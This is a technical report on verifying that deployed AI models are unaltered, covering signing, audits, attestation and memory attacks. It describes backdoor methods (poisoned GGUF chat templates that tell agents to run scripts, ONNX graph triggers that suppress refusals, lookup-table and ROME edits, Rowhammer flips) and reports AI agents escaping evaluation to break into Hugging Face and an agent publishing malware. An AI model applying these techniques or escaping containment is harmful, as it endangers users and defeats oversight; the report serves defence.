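The proof is small because the log is a tree of hashes. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains at the top. To confirm that an entry is in the log, a user needs one neighbouring hash from each level, or about $\log_2 N$ hashes for $N$ entries. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, which is less than a kilobyte. Altering an old entry changes the top hash, so anyone who recorded the earlier top hash can detect the change.

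An insider who can use the company's identity can still produce a signature that passes every check. The log makes that signature visible, but the company will find it only if it watches for entries under its own name. Sigstore's announcement therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says the log helps with monitoring so that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them.

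### Checking before the model loads

CoSAI recommends checking a model right after download and again just before the server loads it into memory. The verifier first confirms that the signer is one the operator has chosen to trust. Without this step, the other checks don't protect against malicious models, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate in their own name and validly sign one.

The verifier then checks the manifest's signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It should reject the package if any file is changed, missing or extra. Extra files matter because some loading software automatically uses a chat template if it finds one in the folder.

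An intruder on the server could still swap a file between the check and the load. The operator can mostly prevent this by keeping the files on read-only storage, or by hashing the bytes as they go into memory. Changes to weights already in memory need other defences.

### Who signs today

NVIDIA is the best-documented signer. According to its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and was the first major model hub to do so. The catalog includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check that signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so they can confirm that their copy matches what NVIDIA published, but not that it matches what Meta released.

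NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. CoSAI advises publishers to sign at the end of training as well, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. Customers get NVIDIA's certificate from the same service as the models, so someone who took over that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A customer who downloads the certificate again each time would miss the change, unlike one who had saved the original.

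Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts more than three million public repositories. Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of the site in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The purchase might eventually lead to far more models being signed.

When an operator approves a model version, it can write its own manifest and have its own keyholders sign it, whether or not the publisher has signed the model. Its servers then need to trust only the operator's keys, and they can check an unsigned model from a small publisher the same way as a signed one from NVIDIA.

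### Random audits of a large fleet

Each server can check its own files every time it starts. But an intruder who controls a server can make it send a stored copy of the correct hash, so the operator also needs an auditor that reads the files directly. Reading a 140 GB model from 1,000 servers requires transferring 140 TB, which falls to 14 TB if the auditor reads from only 100 of them, chosen at random.

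If $m$ of $N$ servers have altered files and the auditor picks $k$ servers, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With 10 altered servers out of 1,000 and 100 audits, this gives

$$P = 1-\frac{900\times 899\times\cdots\times 891}{1000\times 999\times\cdots\times 991}\approx 1-0.347 = 65.3\%$$

If the auditor draws a new random sample every day and the altered files stay in place, the chance of missing all ten for a week is $0.347^7$, or about 0.06%.

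| Altered servers out of 1,000 | Caught by one audit of 100 | Caught within seven daily audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52% |
| 5 | 41% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

Random audits can take a long time to find a single altered server, which may be all an attacker needs to reach one customer. If each server has a 10% chance of being audited on any given day, it takes 29 days of audits to have a 95% chance of catching the altered one. A shuffled rota that covers every server once in ten days guarantees that the auditor reaches it, but an attacker who sees a server pass then knows it won't be audited again until the next round. Adding some random repeat audits reduces this problem.

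The audit also covers only the files on disk, so it can't replace attestation.

### Chat template poisoning and the Mir2k models

People who run models on their own computers often download them in a format called GGUF, which puts the weights, settings and chat template in one file. A chat template can contain conditions, so an attacker can write one that adds an instruction to the model's input whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The added text never appears in the chat window.

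Fogel's earlier work on chat templates tested such backdoors on 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run models. The tests included triggers that stay dormant and templates that hijack an agent's tool calls. In November 2026 a researcher found the method in real attacks.

A November 26 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Hugging Face counts downloads, so the number of people affected may be lower. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious, not counting any that the scan missed.

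An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models on November 22 and 24. Both were "uncensored", meaning someone had removed their refusals. After the weights, each file contained a Windows program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. The software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the file's header points to, so it ignored the program and the model worked normally.

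On November 26, Mir2k rewrote both chat templates. The new templates included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would unpack and start the hidden program. The weights did not change at any point.

Three more models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the models' templates inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

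A hash of the weights alone would not have detected any of this. A hash of the whole GGUF file would have detected the new template, because GGUF stores the template and the weights in the same file. Other common formats keep the template in a separate file, so editing it doesn't change the hashes of the weight files. One of these formats, Safetensors, does rule out the attached program, because its loader rejects a file with leftover bytes.

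Hashes also helped trace the files afterwards. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. But a copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another download service, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick recognised it without downloading the model, because the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing matched the one Düzgün had published.

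### Backdoors in the computation graph and memory tables

Some model formats include a computation graph, which lists the operations the software performs and their order. One such format is ONNX, which many companies use to move models between systems. An attacker who can edit the graph can add operations without changing the trained weights.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) built a backdoor of this kind. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through a model and recorded its internal activity. By subtracting the average activity for one set from the average for the other, they found a direction that controls refusal. They then added a branch to the graph that applies this direction only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt, and disguised the branch as ordinary matrix arithmetic. On harmful requests from a standard test set, the attack's success rate rose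 from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The altered models were only 1.2% slower, so monitoring speed or answer quality would probably not have revealed the change.

A checksum over the weights alone doesn't detect this attack, but a hash of the complete graph changes if even one operation is added. Schulz and colleagues call traditional checksums ineffective here and recommend hashing the complete graph. Hashes need to be compared with care, because ordinary optimisation tools also rewrite graphs. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 ONNX models in which nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy after optimisation. An operator should therefore optimise the model first, then test and hash the file it will deploy.

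The lookup tables mentioned above create a similar gap. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, a 51-billion-parameter table stores values for short sequences of tokens. "Fusion" weights control how strongly each retrieved value is added to the model's computation. Fogel and colleagues retrained only those weights, which make up 0.019% of the model. The altered models complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one test set and 64.0% in another when given a trigger phrase, compared with 0.9% and 0% without it.

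An operator who separately hashed only the main weights and the big table would have missed the attack if the fusion weights fell outside both. Fogel and colleagues wrote a verifier that checks every file of the checkpoint against a signed manifest before loading. It accepted the clean Qwen model, rejected the altered one and flagged exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed. If the publisher distributes the table separately, the manifest should also record which version of the main model the table belongs to.

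### Pinned downloads, remote code and account names

Software that downloads a model by name normally gets the newest version. After Mir2k changed the templates on November 26, software that fetched the latest files received a version with the trigger for the hidden program. Pinning the download to an earlier version would have kept out the trigger but not the program itself. Copies from before that date contain the program without the trigger, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

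An operator pins a download by giving the identifier of one exact revision or the file's expected hash. A branch name or version label isn't enough, because the account's owner can point it to different files. Some download tools can check the hash themselves. For example, a client library on Hex, a package site for the Elixir programming language, returns an error if a file's SHA-256 hash differs from the expected one.

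Code that comes with the model also needs pinning. Some models don't fit the standard loading software, so their configuration points to extra Python files that the loader runs if the user allows it. The configuration can point to code in a second repository, which needs its own pin.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. An AI agent published fake models whose Python files stole passwords and keys, and the code ran before the loader read any weights. One repository contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The agent tested its first model on its own machine and posted its own keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

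Refusing remote code is the safer setting, but it depends on the loader having no bugs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for image models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. The operator should therefore verify the files with a separate program before any loader opens them.

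Account names are weak evidence of who published a model. If a hub lets someone register a name that its previous owner gave up, software that still downloads by that name will fetch the new owner's files. A stranger can also register a company's name before the company does. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a case in which a researcher did this. Employees mistook the account for the official one, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and overwrite.

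Pinning protects against a new owner replacing the files, since the replacements have different hashes. A signature check does too, as long as the trusted identity isn't a name that someone else can take over. Stolen credentials are a separate problem, which Hugging Face (2026) reduced in June by letting automated systems publish models under their own identity, so there is no stored access token to steal.

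### Whether the July 2026 break-in altered any models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were active there for more than four days, so people who had downloaded models had reason to ask whether the files were still genuine.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its container images and software packages were clean. Eleven days later it released a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the intruding agents had gained write access to the company's source code and had opened a pull request to probe its build system. The company's review found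 no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published packages matched their expected hashes.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly distinguishes between access, write permission and published changes. The agents had access and write permission, but Hugging Face found no sign of published changes. No outside investigator had confirmed this when noze wrote its summary.

The evidence is also stronger for the packages than for the models. Hugging Face compared the packages with known hashes, but for the models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Probably nobody altered the models, given how closely the company reconstructed the agents' roughly 17,600 actions. But a customer who had recorded a model's hash before July 9, when the intrusion began, could check in about a minute whether that model had changed. Anyone with a copy that the publisher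 had signed elsewhere could do the same without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

### Backdoors that are already there at signing

A signature can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model when the publisher signed it. Fogel and colleagues state this limit for their own verifier, which would have accepted the altered Qwen model if the publisher had signed that version. They say it would also miss an attacker who controls the build system or the signing keys. Mir2k could have signed its files before uploading them, and every later check would have confirmed that they matched what Mir2k had published.

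CoSAI suggests that publishers also sign statements about how they made a model, including the data and process they used. These statements can be false, and an honest publisher may not know that its training data was poisoned. The statements are most useful after someone discovers a problem, because investigators can then look up which other models used the same data. If the problem is a backdoor and the operator's copies are all identical, they all have it, and the manifest's single root hash is enough to find them and block them from loading again.

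## Proving which model a server has loaded

A server can have the correct model package on disk but load a different model. An intruder might have altered the loading program, or the company running the server might have substituted a smaller model to save money.

A dishonest operator can make a server report the approved hash whatever model it is running, so the evidence has to come from a part of the machine that the operator can't easily change. Many recent processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the operating system and encrypts its memory. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines, and some NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential-computing mode. A TEE can also give a distant client evidence of what it is running, which is called remote attestation.

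### From the first boot step to a signed report

The chip maker puts a secret key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key. That key is the hardware root of trust, on which every later step depends. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the serving code.

The chip keeps the results in registers that software can't set directly. Documentation from the vendor Prem lists one TDX fingerprint for the virtual machine's initial image and others for components loaded after boot. Each new component updates a register by a rule of this form, where $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ means joining two strings:

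$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, H(\text{component})\big)$$

Malicious software that loads late can add to this record but can't erase its own entry. To restore the approved value, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible.

The serving code then hashes the weights it has loaded. The chip itself cannot identify a language model, so the hash is reliable only because the earlier measurements identify the program that computed it.

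Next, the client sends the server a fresh random number, or nonce. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic report as

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{Hash}(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

where $sk$ is a signing key that the hardware protects. Without the nonce, a server could save a good report on Monday, load another model on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

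The client sends its data only if the report passes four checks:

- The signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate.
- The nonce is the one the client just sent.
- Every measurement equals an approved value.
- The firmware is recent enough, and debug mode, which could let the host look inside the TEE, is off.

A dishonest server could still forward the nonce to a genuine machine, return that machine's report and then process the data itself. To prevent this, the TEE creates an encryption key pair, keeps the private key inside and puts the public key in the report. The client encrypts its data with that public key, so only the machine that produced the report can read it.

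The owner of a model can also require attestation from a machine before giving it the weights. Slides from the certificate company DigiCert show a deployment in which a key service released the model's decryption key only after the machine had attested, with an entry in Sigstore's public log.

A report describes the machine at one moment, so a client with a long-running connection needs new reports from time to time. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public review draft, is an attempt to standardise this. An April revision added post-quantum requirements, which matter because anyone who can break the signature scheme can forge a report.

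### What the report must cover besides the weights

The model usually runs on a GPU, so the client needs evidence about the GPU as well as the CPU. The client also needs measurements of the serving code and its settings, because either could contain a steering rule like Camargo's. The manifest's root hash can represent the whole model package, but separately loaded adapters, the system prompt and the sampling settings need their own entries.

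Duddu and He also attach a report to each answer. If $\pi$ is the system prompt, $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ the signed hash of the input and $\sigma_{M}$ the signed hash of the weights, including any adapter, the report is

$$\sigma_{\text{inf}} = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{Hash}(\pi,\ \sigma_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_{M},\ \text{output}),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

This ties one answer to one model and one system prompt. An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret can publish only the prompt's hash, and customers can detect an edit without reading the text. With a system like this, the reports would have stopped matching the published hash after the unreviewed change to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

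Fetched web pages have no approved hash to match, but the TEE can still hash each page the model reads, which is useful in an investigation.

### Hashing the weights once at startup

Duddu and He built these reports into what they call a trusted model environment, which lets parties who don't trust one another run a language model on their private data. For example, two parties with confidential lists of suspicious bank accounts could learn which types of fraud appear on both lists without showing each other the accounts.

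The test machine combined an Intel TDX processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing the weights took 58.4 seconds for Ministral-8B, 59.1 for OLMo-2-7B and 65.1 for Gemma-2-9B. These models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question, so hashing the weights before every answer would have made answers take 21 to 32 times as long. The system therefore hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result.

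Even one hash could be slow for a large model. At 2 bytes per weight, eight billion weights fill 16 GB, so the program hashed about 0.27 GB per second. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take eight and a half minutes. This may be partly because the program computes a single hash over all the weights, which requires processing them in order. Hashing the files separately, as OMS does, would let several processor cores share the work.

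Signing adds very little time by comparison. In the question-answering test, hardware reports increased the running time by 0.07% to 0.13%. This overhead fell about 24-fold when the TEE created its own signing key, had the hardware attest that key once and used it for all later reports.

Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model inside a TEE slows it by less than 7%. Cryptographic methods can keep the data private without a trusted chip, but one they cite takes about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

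A hash taken at startup can't reveal later changes, such as a flipped bit in memory. The design depends on the trusted execution environment (TEE) to keep the loaded weights intact, and leaves side-channel attacks on the TEE out of scope.

### Spot checks on a phone

Phones often can't fit a language model inside a TEE, because Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones, provides only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory. The TEE can instead run the model one piece at a time, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *AttestLLM* that this made generating a token take almost six times as long for models with 4-bit weights and more than seven times as long for models with 8-bit weights.

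AttestLLM is meant for device makers who worry that a reseller will replace the installed model. Before shipping a device, the maker hides a watermark in the model by adjusting each layer slightly, so that secret test inputs produce a chosen string of bits when the layer's output is multiplied by a secret matrix. On the device, the model runs in ordinary memory, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) regularly copies a few randomly chosen layers into an enlarged secure area to check them for the watermark. Models without the watermark still matched 55% to 81% of the bits, so the TEE accepts only a perfect match. If a layer fails, the device stops the model.

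With a check every 100 tokens, generating a token took 9.3% longer on average for 4-bit models and 8.3% longer for 8-bit ones. Energy use rose by 7.3% and 7.0%, respectively.

The chance of escaping a check follows the same formula as the random audits of a server fleet. Suppose an attacker has altered 4 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, and the TEE checks 4 layers at a time. The attacker escapes one check if all four come from the 32 unaltered layers:

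$$p=\frac{\binom{32}{4}}{\binom{36}{4}}=\frac{35{,}960}{58{,}905}\approx 0.61$$

A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten checks, and the chance of escaping all of them is

$$0.61^{10}\approx 0.007$$

An attacker who alters only one layer is much harder to catch. The chance of escaping one check is 32/36, or 89%, and the chance of escaping ten in a row is 31%. It takes 26 checks to bring the chance of escaping them all below 5%, and by then the altered model has produced about 2,600 tokens.

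The calculation also assumes that an altered layer always fails. Zhang and colleagues retrained four layers of Llama 3 8B and all four failed, but a smaller edit might leave the watermark readable. Hashing the sampled layers would probably be better for a defender who only wants to know whether frozen weights have changed.

The method is also hard to transfer to the cloud because AttestLLM relies on the operating system to report changes to the model's memory. On a rented server, the company the customer wants to check may control that operating system.

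### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented large deployment of attestation for AI is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, in which each server, or node, runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that node. A separate security processor loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the node is running. Apple protects the model files the same way as the code. It also left out remote shells, so its own staff can't log in to a node during an outage and change something.

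Apple adds the measurements of every production release to a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. The request includes the device's choice of model and inference settings.

Suppose someone at Apple wanted to serve one user, Alice, a special version that saved her conversations. Her phone would refuse to send anything to a node running an unlogged version. If Apple added the version to the log, anyone could see the entry, and Apple couldn't remove it without detection. This protection works only if Alice's phone and outside researchers see the same log.

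Apple would also have trouble steering Alice to that version. A relay run by another company hides her IP address, and a single-use credential shows that she is authorized without identifying her. The load balancer therefore chooses nodes without access to the sender's identity. If 10 of 1,000 nodes ran the special version and requests were spread evenly, each of Alice's requests would have a 1% chance of reaching one, the same as everyone else's.

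The log doesn't prevent Apple from giving every user a bad version. Researchers can inspect the software, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it. During that time outsiders may know that a new version exists without being able to examine it.

On June 8, 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to Google's data centres to run larger models that it had built with technology from Google's Gemini. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new nodes combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential-computing mode and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple still approves all PCC software, and its devices reject servers running any other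 software.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. In June, Apple said the Google nodes would reach the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

### Attacks with physical access

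In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker places a device called an interposer between the memory modules and their slots, where it can record all the data that passes through. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000.

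The data on those wires is encrypted, but in a predictable way. For a key $K$, the chip computes

$$\text{ciphertext} = E_K(\text{address},\ \text{data})$$

The encryption formula has no random part, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the value has repeated. A program that signs something with a secret key writes values that depend on the key, and the pattern of repeats can eventually reveal the key. Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, uses an interposer to make several addresses lead to the same place in memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks exploit the same predictable encryption.

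The theft of attestation keys is the most serious result for someone checking which model is running. Whoever has a stolen key can sign a report for the approved model while running any other model, even on a machine with no TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. According to the post, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, so the researchers could run AI workloads that appeared to have TEE protection but had none.

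Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to the same forum post, Intel did not assign the flaw a number in the public vulnerability catalogue and said that a microcode update couldn't fix the memory encryption. AMD planned no firmware update. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that a fix requires new encryption hardware inside the processor. Software therefore can't repair the flaw, and servers already in use will probably stay vulnerable for years.

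How much interposers matter depends on whom the customer distrusts. A guarded data centre makes it hard for an outsider to install one, and attestation still protects against a network intruder. Attestation gives much weaker protection against the company that owns the building. A small hosting company that rents out "confidential" GPUs has physical access to them and may have a reason to run a cheaper model.

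*TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation operating a machine should endorse it, so that clients can consider who has access to the hardware. Apple's ledger serves a similar purpose. With the second root of trust, an attacker who stole an Intel key would still have to forge evidence from another vendor. For the nodes in its own data centres, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when it arrives.

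### Relying on the chip maker

Even if nobody opens the server, the client has to trust the company that made the chip. Duddu and He explicitly assume that any report signed with the maker's attestation key is true. If the maker certified a key that existed only on someone's laptop, clients could not tell from the report.

A design error by the chip maker can have the same effect. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how to extract the secret seed behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. The attack exploits a flaw in how the chip's security processor decrypts firmware to take over that processor, then reads the seed from permanent storage with weak access controls. The chip derives its signing keys from this seed and its firmware version. An attacker with the seed can therefore sign a report that lists the firmware as up to date, and the client's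 version check will pass.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists AMD's SEV firmware, Intel's TDX modules and Arm's Trusted Firmware among the components with public source code. Outsiders can look for mistakes in that code, but they can't examine the circuits or see who has copies of the chip makers' keys. If a vendor offers no attestation, its customers can only test the answers they get, which is weaker evidence but doesn't depend on a chip maker.

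### Known code can still behave badly

A matching measurement, like a valid signature, doesn't show that a model behaves well. A sleeper-agent model that passed its approval tests would also pass attestation every time, including when its trigger appeared.

Software with ordinary bugs can also pass attestation. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC node as it boots. An attacker who could supply the node's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect operational data to an outside server. One function meant to validate the configuration was empty in the source code. The program was part of Apple's published software, so a measurement matching that release would have confirmed only that the node was running the flawed program.

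Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder, found the flaw, and Apple paid him $150,000, according to Amir (2026) in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. He found it in a research environment that Apple provides for testing real PCC software. After a discovery like this, an operator can release a repaired version and remove the old measurements from its approved list. Clients will then refuse any server that still reports the old measurements.

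## Protecting weights while they are in memory

Attestation at startup shows which weights a server has loaded, but those weights may stay in memory for weeks. An ordinary model reads all its weights from memory for each new token, without rereading the file on disk. If a value in memory changes, every later answer depends on the changed value, even though the file still has the approved hash.

Malicious software in the serving process can overwrite the weights. The serving program may also have a built-in function for replacing them. Even a program with no access to the weights can sometimes change them by physically disturbing the memory chips.

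### Code that rewrites weights in the running process

Most AI models run in Python programs that import dozens of packages written by other people. Importing a package runs its setup code, which has the same access to GPU memory as the rest of the program. In April 2026, two releases of lightning, a package for training models, contained code that stole credentials as soon as a program imported the package.

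A malicious library could alter a model in memory, as Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated in *Hands Off*. They work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring software. In their lab, a small language model gave a completely different answer to the same question after its program imported such a library. The library waited until the program put the model into evaluation mode, then edited the weights in GPU memory. It opened no files and started no new processes, so security software that monitors those activities had nothing to detect.

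The edit used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a research method from 2022. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents a subject goes in, and a vector of facts about that subject comes out. To make the matrix return a new vector $v$ for that subject, the simplest edit is to add

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{T}}{\lVert k\rVert^{2}}$$

This has the same form as the matrix that reproduces the effect of a context, except that here someone really does write it into memory. For example, take

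$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit changes the output for $k$ from $(1,3)$ to $(4,3)$. A subject with the vector $(0,1)$ still gets $(2,1)$, but a subject with the vector $(1,1)$ overlaps with $k$, so its output changes from $(3,4)$ to $(6,4)$. The vectors of real subjects also overlap, so the full method uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce these side effects. If this works, a general quality test probably won't reveal the edit.

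Stealthium's sensor traces each piece of GPU work back to the Python code that requested it, and the company is developing a way to detect the weight changes themselves. Prevention takes less effort, since an operator can pin every package by its hash, as it does with the model, and load only the packages the server needs into the process.

### Functions for changing a live model

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, can load an adapter in response to a web request if the operator has enabled that feature. SGLang can also replace a model's weights without a restart. This saves time in reinforcement learning, where the weights change after every training step. On a production server, anyone who can reach such a function can change the model without a malicious package or a hardware fault.

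Some operators need these functions, for example to serve one base model with a different adapter for each customer, but using them makes attestation harder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that current systems can't attest to a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while checking each part efficiently. A report made at startup also won't list adapters that the server loads later.

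An operator that runs one fixed model should disable live updates. The main drawback is that each approved change then requires a restart. Reading a 140 GB model from disk at 5 GB per second takes 28 seconds, and other servers can handle requests meanwhile. An operator that needs live updates should let only its deployment system reach the live-update functions, accept only adapters listed in the manifest and log every load.

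### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Activating one row to read it makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates rows so often that a nearby bit flips before its next refresh. The flipped bit can be in another program's memory, even though the attacking program only reads its own.

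*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a separate GPU. The target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The card has a defence that tracks up to 16 frequently activated rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip) and refreshes their neighbours early. An attacker can overwhelm it by using 17 or more rows, but then has to divide the activations among them. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of one row within a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. A simple program produced about 100,000 activations in that time, or 5,900 for each of 17 rows. Running many threads in parallel raised this to about 16,000 for each of 24 rows.

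The attack produced eight bit flips in the four memory banks the researchers tested. They used single flips against five image classifiers whose owner shared the card with the attacker. Accuracy fell to about 0.1% or lower in all five, a loss of 56 to 80 percentage points. ResNet50, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The researchers moved each model in memory up to 50 times so that the flip would hit different weights, and eight attempts were usually enough to ruin the model. Two of the four flips they tried did almost no damage because those flips hit less important bits within each weight.

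The classifiers stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that encode a number $E$, and ten fraction bits that encode a number $m$:

$$x = (-1)^{s}\times 2^{E-15}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

A weight of 0.046875 equals $1.5\times 2^{-5}$, so $E$ is 10, or 01010 in binary, and $m$ is 512. Flipping one bit has these effects:

| Bit flipped | New value of the weight |
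|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0469055 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.03125 |
| Sign bit | −0.046875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.09375 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3,072 |

Most weights are smaller than 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to $E$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Suppose a layer adds up 4,096 terms of about 0.047 with random signs. The total is typically around $0.047\times\sqrt{4096}\approx 3$, so a single term raised to 3,072 by a flip overwhelms all the others. The error then spreads through the later layers.

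Whole-number formats limit the damage from a flipped bit. An 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127, so attacks on these weights usually need more flips. But *SBFA* (2025) describes a search for a single flip that can break a large language model with either integer or floating-point weights.

### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) after GPUHammer. With ECC on, the A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two. ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, because each of its eight flips was in a different row. However, three flips can look like a single error, which the card then "corrects" to another wrong value. ECC uses about 6% of the memory,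 and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine learning tasks.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much stronger attack. Earlier GPU attacks activated their target rows and decoy rows equally often. The researchers found that the card's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so an attacker can spend most of the time activating the target rows and add enough decoys just before the defence acts. They also found a way to keep the GPU from merging repeated reads. With ECC off, the A6000 had 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. The smaller RTX A5000 had 377,552 per gigabyte.

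More flips make it much likelier that two will fall in the same 16 bytes. A gigabyte contains $N = 2^{30}/16$, or about 67 million, groups of 16 bytes. If $f$ flips are scattered at random, the expected number of groups with two flips is about

$$\frac{f^{2}}{2N}$$

The formula predicts 0.000002 double flips per gigabyte from GPUHammer's 16 flips and 98 from GPUThor's 114,488. The four banks tested on the A6000 hold half a gigabyte, so the formula predicts about 49 double flips in them, and the researchers found 53.

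They then turned on ECC and attacked the A6000 again. The card reported 94 errors that it couldn't correct, about one per hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. The card also reported one triple flip as corrected even though the data was still wrong.

Besides crashing the card, an attacker can flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. GPUThor did this to give an ordinary program access to memory it wasn't allowed to touch, and from there full control of the host computer. With ECC on, the attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out, compared with 1.1 minutes for the whole process on the same card with ECC off. GPUThor didn't use this access to edit a model, but a program that can write anywhere in GPU memory could make a ROME edit without getting a package into the victim's process.

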